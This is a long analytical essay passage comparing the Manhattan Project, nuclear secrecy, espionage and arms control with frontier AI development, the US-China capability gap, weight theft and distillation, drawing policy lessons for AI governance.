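# Nuclear weapons development, arms control and nonproliferation as precedents for AI

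## How nuclear weapons and advanced AI are built

Nuclear weapons get their explosive energy from changes in the nuclei of atoms. The United States built and used the first ones in 1945, and governments have tried to limit them ever since. They have done this partly through arms control, meaning agreements on how many weapons states may hold or which ones they may test, and partly through nonproliferation, the effort to keep more states from getting the bomb. Many people who want to govern artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed inspection agencies, treaties, equipment controls and crash programmes modelled on nuclear ones. How well these would work for AI depends in part on what it takes to make a bomb and what it takes to make an AI model.

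### Fission and fissile material

Some heavy atoms, such as those of uranium-235, split when a neutron strikes them, a process called fission. Each split releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. With enough of the right material in one place (a critical mass), the reaction sustains itself. A power reactor keeps the reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it grow until the material blows apart.

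A nuclear weapon requires either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are together called fissile material. Neither can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only about 0.7% uranium-235. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. Most power reactors need a few percent, and weapons need about 90%. Ordinary chemistry does not separate the two forms because they are the same element, so enrichment plants must repeatedly exploit the roughly 1% difference in their mass. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactor operators make it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the intensely radioactive fuel, which is called reprocessing.

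Producing these materials was the hard part of building the first bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, points out that physicists all over the world knew about chain reactions, critical mass and the basic ideas of enrichment well before Hiroshima, but lacked the chemistry, metallurgy, engineering know-how and enormous plants. German scientists were wrong about several things but not hopelessly behind. In Wellerstein's judgement, their errors mattered much less than Germany's failure to turn laboratory understanding into an industrial programme.

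### The Manhattan Project as an industrial programme

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, was named after the location of its first headquarters, on Broadway in New York. The US Army Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942, under General Leslie Groves for most of that time, until the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. The project had three main sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium; Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium; and the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed and assembled the weapons under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the government used wartime powers of compulsory purchase to get the land, displacing Native American tribes and farming communities, some with only 30 days to leave.

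The Manhattan Project's spending shows where the difficulty lay. The figures below, in dollars of the time, cover spending through the end of 1945 and appear in both Wellerstein's article and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The last column gives how much of each sum was spent on "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs.

| Site or item | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Spent on plant |
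|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials (mostly uranium) | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending, and Los Alamos for 4%. K-25, a single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, cost almost seven times as much as Los Alamos, the subject of most books and films about the project. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

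The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, a large sum for an unproven weapon but a little under 1% of what it spent on the Second World War. In 1996 dollars, Brookings estimates that the country spent about $20 billion on the bomb up to August 1945, compared with $64 billion on tanks. By then the project had produced four devices: one for the test, two for Japan and one that stayed unused. Nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant, so the government had mainly bought a production system that could keep making bombs.

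The workforce grew just as fast, from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand of these workers at most. The peak understates how many people worked on the project, because turnover was high, and construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workers in an average month. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the end of the war. That is roughly one American in every 250 or 300, although some people may have been hired more than once.

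Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The United States tested a plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then destroyed Hiroshima with a uranium bomb on 6 August and Nagasaki with a plutonium bomb on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, probably had one by the late 1960s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. India tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built a handful of weapons but gave them up around 1990, leaving nine nuclear-armed states. *World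 nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86% of them American or Russian.

### How developers make a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, make most of them. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, so the output is gibberish. In training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments. Further rounds of training reward the model for useful answers and for finishing tasks, such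 as writing software that runs.

This arithmetic runs on specialised chips, tens of thousands of them or more, wired together in data centres. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The research group Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took roughly 5×10^26 operations. Newer models may well have used more.

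Epoch AI converts operations into money with a simple formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The first part gives the number of chip-hours. Epoch uses a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second for one chip. If the chips reach 40% of that peak and rent for $2 an hour, the Grok 4 figure implies about 350 million chip-hours and a cost of about $700 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take nearly five months to complete the run. The 40% and the $2 are illustrative assumptions, but the result is the right order of magnitude. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, drawn from Epoch's data to July 2026, shows the most expensive run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

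One training run costs a small fraction of what the Manhattan Project did, which was about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of developing AI, since developers also pay for experiments, salaries, and the chips that serve the finished model to users. A more important difference is that each new bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas anyone who has the file containing a finished model's weights can copy it at almost no cost.

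### Four contrasts

The atomic bomb began as a government project, whereas frontier AI began as a commercial one. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites a count for 2023 in which companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two. The Manhattan Project also relied on companies, and contractors employed nearly all of its workers. But the US government was the only customer and could have stopped the work at any time. No single buyer has that power over AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that commercial incentives will shape how AI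 capabilities develop and where they spread, and that national security will depend on that.

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that "political economy" separates the AI race from the Manhattan Project. By this he means private fortunes, debt and financial engineering. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Nobody can say exactly how large a crash would follow a halt to AI today, but investors, employees and pension funds have a stake in AI continuing, and no comparable group had a stake in the bomb in 1943.

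Unlike a nuclear weapon, a frontier model is also not built for one particular purpose. Fission has both civilian and military uses, but Klyman and Piliero argue that there is a workable line between them. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to weapon grade or separating plutonium. AI has no equivalent line, since a system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help someone make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero slightly overstate how clear the nuclear line is, because France reprocesses spent fuel commercially and the plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it to 90%. Still, inspectors have something definite to look for in a nuclear programme, and it is much less clear what they would look for in a model that writes both spam and office email.

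Moving reactors, fuel and specialists across a border is hard to hide, whereas a model's weights can be sent over a network or carried on a hard drive. Klyman and Piliero note that many models only a generation behind the best are free to download. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards with a little extra training. The contrast is weaker for building a frontier model, which still takes large numbers of advanced chips. These come from so few suppliers that they form a chokepoint somewhat like fissile material. Running a copied model also takes chips, and many of them if it serves millions of users, but a government cannot recall weights that are already out.

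Finally, people in 1945 knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Klyman and Piliero say that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has had no such event. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security studies centre, CISAC, calls it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warns that such all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. Even after Hiroshima, the NPT took 23 years, though negotiators in that period did not have to argue about whether the danger was real.

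### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

American officials have still made the comparison. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defined AGI as systems that match or beat human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

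The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest in the US defence priority system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Groves had won similar power over scarce materials in 1942. Otherwise the plan looks rather unlike its namesake, because it would speed up an existing private industry, whereas the Manhattan Project created a new one that the government owned.

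The language has since spread through the executive branch. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and his department said in a post that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). The White House has linked its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the same precedent, as Tooze notes in a Chinese-language column for Caixin, *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026). He argues there that the comparison is too comforting, because it lends the present urgency and drama while offering a cleaned-up picture of it. He adds in his newsletter that people who invoke the nuclear race are invoking a danger that somebody managed.

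In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She finds the analogy half right on command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions, so both bear a great deal of responsibility. But a launch kills directly and within the hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, through users the company may never have heard of. Gibbons argues that the US government needs space and time to deal with the many threats that advanced AI might bring. That need is hard to reconcile with a crash programme, whose main attraction is speed.

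Others object to the race itself. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* describes a "Manhattan Trap". Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage. If they are right, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence, and the project could provoke the conflict it was meant to win. The article also warns that racing makes developers more likely to lose control of their systems, and that superintelligence could undermine liberal democracy at home.

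Fear of a German bomb drove many of the Manhattan Project's scientists. *Are you really in a race?* argues that this fear was mistaken, because Germany had considered a nuclear sprint and decided against it. That history is a warning for AI, though the parallel is imperfect because China's AI companies are openly competing. Still, good Chinese models are not enough to show whether the Chinese state is racing for AGI in the way the commission proposed that Washington should.

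### What scholars use the analogy for

If the two technologies differ this much, it is fair to ask why researchers keep comparing them. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to derive lessons for AI. She sorts them into four problem areas:

- the early development and governance of a transformative technology, mostly the years from the discovery of fission to the first failed plans for international control
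- international security risks and strategy, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, where the favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes
- domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear power and other hazardous industries

The works themselves list many of the differences above and add others, such as the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of checking what software can do. Most scholars who address the question also decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.

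Hatz's main finding is that much of this work would still be useful even if the two domains had little in common. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help analysts say exactly how AI differs. Nuclear history offers failures to learn from, and differences between the domains can also be instructive. For example, learning why an IAEA for AI would struggle is useful in itself. The radical plans of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss radical plans now, since serious people once proposed to hand all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

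This is a good defence of the research, though it covers less than it may seem to. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, so writers who considered the analogy and dropped it were unlikely to be included. Her third use can also support opposite policies. If the plans of 1946 make international control thinkable, the events of 1942 to 1945 do the same for a national crash programme, and the commission in Washington chose the second precedent. Hatz also reports a more basic caution from the historians in her sample, which is that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test which of its decisions made the difference.

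## Secrecy, espionage and the length of the American lead

A crash programme like the one the commission recommended in 2024 gives a country an advantage only until its rivals catch up. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted a little over four years, despite censorship, secret laboratories and, later, a law that made nuclear knowledge secret from the moment it existed.

### Physicists censor themselves

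The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), only one other person, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union, had the idea in the next five years. The idea became obvious after news of fission broke in January 1939, and Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all reached it within about a week of one another.

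Szilard asked Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about their fission research. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority of the small group discussing it. Joliot-Curie's team refused, and published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. The April paper reported how many neutrons each fission released, and the number was high enough for a chain reaction. Fermi then saw no point in withholding his results. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed immediately. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest, since they wanted credit for their discoveries. Niels Bohr opposed secrecy on principle because he thought science had to be open to rise above national disputes.

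The historian Spencer Weart finds that the physicists' self-censorship did not become "fairly complete" until more than a year later. By then Szilard had persuaded Fermi to withhold his work on graphite as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton not to publish the idea behind the plutonium bomb. But in 1940 the *Physical Review* still printed the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and other physicists protested. That year Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission before printing them. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, later sent the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 articles and letters on nuclear physics that might be unwise to publish (APS News, 2024). One of them, on the experiments that produced plutonium,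 had reached the journal in January 1941.

Graphite is the best evidence that this censorship did some good. German scientists measured it wrongly, gave up on it and depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's withheld result might have shown them their mistake. But according to Ord, Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would surely have had more German readers, but it might not have changed their programme.

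The halt in publication also gave the Soviets a clue. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, searched foreign journals for uranium research and found that it had stopped appearing. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries had classified the work and were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials, and eventually to Stalin. It is unclear how much his letters mattered, because Soviet spies had already sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret bomb study, the MAUD report, in September 1941. Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to hide the gap in the journals.

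### Compartments, the Smyth Report and "born secret"

When Groves took over in 1942, he made compartmentalisation the main rule of security, so people learned only what their own jobs required. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were enriching uranium. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks after becoming president.

This made the work less safe. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them that one was possible. Los Alamos had to insist that they learn some of the physics. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer won an exception to Groves's rule, and scientists from different divisions discussed their problems together. That openness probably helped them finish in time, but it also made it easier for the Soviet spies among them to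 gather information.

Groves knew that the scientists would scatter after the war and talk, so he commissioned a public account, the Smyth Report. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and covered enrichment, reactors and plutonium production but left out several key details of the weapons. The report was meant to make clear what could be disclosed, so that prosecutors could charge anyone who revealed more. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, an effect that can shut a reactor down, but the government soon cut the sentence from the second version. Ord reports that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

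Outsiders could also use the report to work out much more on their own. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania did so, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts. By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a volume for publication, which displeased the War Department. Manhattan Project veterans were arguing at the time that there was "no secret to be kept".

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or generating power from it, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Unlike ordinary government secrets, restricted data is "born secret", meaning that no official has to classify it. The rule applies even to someone who works out such data at home from public sources. The act allowed the death penalty for people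 who passed on restricted data with intent to harm the United States. It also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, from this information, and Britain went on to develop its own bomb.

The main test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and factory visits. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked it, reasoning that a mistaken decision to publish could contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November, after a delay of about six months that had made it famous. Because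 the case was dropped, the appeal court never ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

### What the spies passed on

Soviet intelligence collected about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. Two physicists at Los Alamos were among its most valuable sources. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, joined the British programme in 1941 and was already working for the Soviets when he reached Los Alamos in August 1944. He passed on detailed documents about the plutonium bomb. In October 1944, Theodore Hall, an American still in his teens, described the same weapon to the Soviets and explained how to purify plutonium. The Soviets could check one man's information against the other's. The device they tested in 1949 was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

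Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better on physicists than money, which was rarely the motive for spying. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time, and Washington was openly sending it industrial goods and know-how.

Ord reports that historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. Richard Rhodes, whose histories of the bomb he relies on, favours two, mainly because the Soviets heard about the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. That seems a little high, because the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Its head, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading for more support in September 1944, in a letter to Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive has translated. The project also had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, far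 less than the 50 or so needed for a graphite reactor.

Spies could not supply uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, partly to deny it to others. The Soviets got round the shortage by seizing German stocks in 1945, which Kurchatov said brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. On these figures, the captured stocks saved as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying. The Soviets then mined their own territory and eastern Europe, and the Western monopoly stopped mattering because low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control.

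When the Americans bombed Hiroshima, they themselves revealed the vital fact that an affordable programme could produce a working bomb. Until then, a government considering such a programme could not be sure of this. Stalin expanded the Soviet programme immediately after the bombing.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, and his colleague James Conant told the secretary of war in September 1944 that the lead would last "no more than three or four years", in the words of Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. In 1945 Groves suggested about 20 years. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

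| Forecaster | Implied date of first Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, counting from their memo | September 1947 to September 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Bush and Conant, counting from the first American test | July 1948 to July 1949 | 1 to 13 months too early |
| Groves | About 1965 | About 16 years too late |
| CIA, most probable date | Mid-1953 | Almost 4 years too late |
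| CIA, earliest possible date | Mid-1950 | About 10 months too late |

Bush and Conant made the best forecast because they assumed that competent scientists elsewhere could repeat what American ones had done. Groves, who had built the factories, thought that Soviet industry could not match them, especially without good ore. The CIA's date also rested largely on how much uranium it believed the Soviets could obtain. Counting uranium was sensible, but the agency had poor information on Soviet supplies. It repeated its estimate of mid-1953 in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and more than two weeks after an American aircraft had picked up the radioactive debris.

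The American lead on the hydrogen bomb was shorter. The United States tested its first true hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that used fusion nine months later, though it got most of its energy from fission, and their first true hydrogen bomb followed in November 1955. The lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. Spying probably does little to explain the short lead, because Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946 and the Americans found a workable design only in 1951. By then the Soviets had reactors, laboratories and thousands of trained people. China likewise already has a large AI industry, so the hydrogen bomb is probably a better guide to the present competition than the first atomic bomb.

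### The American lead over China in AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American score. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

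Later estimates are mostly similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) prematurely declared the lead gone. The two government institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the best systems at cyber tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

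Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Futurism quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking of AI models. A small difference in score can still take months to close, and models now improve more in that time than they used to. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead means handling tasks more than three times as long. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company with a better model in its own laboratory may have a longer lead than they show.

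Secrecy is a much smaller part of the AI competition than it was of the nuclear competition in the 1940s. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists it among the main differences between the two cases, since AI research is more international and more public than bomb research was. China, which is behind, now publishes the most. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says that China's frontier laboratories have, with some exceptions, openly published details of their models. American companies tend to keep theirs private, but for commercial reasons, so someone in Flerov's position today could not infer much about a government project from their silence.

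### Stolen weights and distillation

Most of what the Soviets stole was know-how, and they still had to build mines, reactors and chemical plants to use it, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product. The Chinese company Z.AI has designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, or weights. Stored at one byte each, these would fit on a single large hard drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transmit them in about seven hours. This is why some developers limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights.

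Stealing a model's weights would still not give a country a lasting lead. The thief needs chips to run the model and learns little from the weights about how to train the next version. If the developer keeps improving the model, the stolen copy is out of date within months. But those months may be enough for a hacker to do harm, or for a state that is seven months behind to catch up.

The best-known public cases involve insiders and leaks. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese firms, and a jury later convicted him. Ding's files were closer than the LLaMA weights to what Fuchs passed on, because they described how to build the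 machinery. Public evidence that a government has stolen a frontier model's weights is much thinner, though a government that succeeded would have good reason to hide it.

There is far more evidence of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne published. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors. It cannot reproduce everything the better model does, and it still takes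 computing power.

Accounts differ on how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The most useful evidence is a delay at Z.AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed the November release date for its new flagship model partly because American companies had begun to block distillation. New American limits on access to chips may delay the model further. The claim that blocking distillation contributed to the delay comes from one unnamed source, but if it is correct, Z.AI was getting some benefit from distillation.

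Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, has no close nuclear parallel, because no country learned to make plutonium by buying it from the American plant at Hanford. An AI company makes money by selling its model's answers to millions of strangers, some of whom will use them to train their own models. The company can watch for suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but it cannot sell access to its best model and keep that model entirely secret.

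### Whether a lead leaves time for safety

Ord uses the Soviet spies to argue against the suggestion that a leading developer could build more powerful AI first and sort out safety and control just before its systems reach general intelligence. Spies took key ideas from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after the breakthrough, even though the work was done in wartime at guarded sites. If an AI project as secure as Los Alamos leaked at the same rate, its rivals would be just behind it and it would have almost no time left for safety at the end. Ord concludes that work on safety and control has to go on alongside AI development.

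Ord raises the objection that only the Soviets spied this well, since they had invested heavily in espionage and could recruit from communist circles abroad. He thinks spying will probably keep working anyway, and that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers now as communism did then.

A more serious problem is that leaked ideas did not end the American lead. Moscow had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but needed almost four more years to make one, mostly because it had to find uranium and build plants. A shortage of chips could hold back an AI rival in the same way. Epoch AI's newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) estimated that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors combined. But a rival that stole a model's weights could skip the training run, and Chinese companies are only months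 behind even with the present chip shortage. A single company's lead is shorter still. Anthropic and OpenAI released top models 30 days apart in the summer of 2026, so a company that stopped for half a year to work on safety would be overtaken by another American company before a Chinese one.

Ord's conclusion therefore holds up better than the comparison he draws it from. Some safety work has to come late, because researchers cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and a lead of a few months would be valuable for that work. More secrecy could lengthen the lead, but Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe think it can badly damage an organisation's deliberations, as it did with Oak Ridge's uranium stores, and the trust that cooperation needs. A developer who planned to spend the last part of a lead on safety would also have to know when it had begun. In September 1949, the month after the first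 Soviet test, the CIA thought that the United States probably had almost four years left.

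## What scientists could influence, from 1945 to Pugwash

Like Bush and Conant, other scientists on the bomb project expected the American monopoly to be short. From early 1944 they asked the American and British governments to prepare for its end, and by mid-1945 some were asking Washington not to bomb Japanese cities without warning. They changed almost nothing before Hiroshima, but a year later many of them helped take control of atomic energy away from the Army.

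### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in London how far the Allied atomic bomb project had got. After some weeks at Los Alamos, he decided that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. Aaserud (2006) explains in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr thought silence would destroy a wartime ally's trust, and with it the chance to negotiate control of the weapon.

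Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes parts of the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. He proposed a small first step, in which the Allies would discuss what concessions each was ready to make for common security. Scientists who knew one another could make the first informal contacts. He ultimately hoped for an arrangement that would open every major industrial and military enterprise to international control. In March 1945, he also warned that if the Americans waited until the weapon was well advanced, their offer would look like coercion.

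Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. The president of the Royal Society had worried, correctly, that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would not get through to a preoccupied prime minister. Churchill spent much of the interview talking to his own science adviser, Lord Cherwell. Roosevelt was much friendlier on 26 August and promised to take the matter up with Churchill. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, rejected telling the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

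The suspicion came mainly from a letter in which the physicist Peter Kapitza had invited Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had shown the letter to British intelligence and declined the invitation. He had also discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice without security clearance, who got him his meeting with Roosevelt.

Other officials heard a garbled version of the proposal. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a White House meeting on 22 September at which Roosevelt was "very much disturbed in regard to security". Bush thought Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and keep the peace afterwards through Anglo-American control, which is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush feared that too exclusive a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, so he agreed with Bohr more than he realized.

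Bohr's plan probably would not have worked. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so telling Stalin about it would have revealed much less than Churchill feared, and Stalin might not have been very grateful.

### The Franck Report, the petition and the poll

Leo Szilard, at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, wrote his own warning to Roosevelt in March 1945. Einstein's letter seeking an appointment for him lay unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the president died on 12 April. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), Szilard was then sent to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviets "more manageable".

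In June seven scientists at the laboratory, including Szilard, made the case more fully in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that if the United States attacked Japan by surprise, it would lose the trust it needed for an agreement on control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They said the United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

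They also had an argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should put off even a demonstration and extend its lead, because the race would start in earnest the morning after the first use. They guessed that other nations would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which was about right for the Soviet Union.

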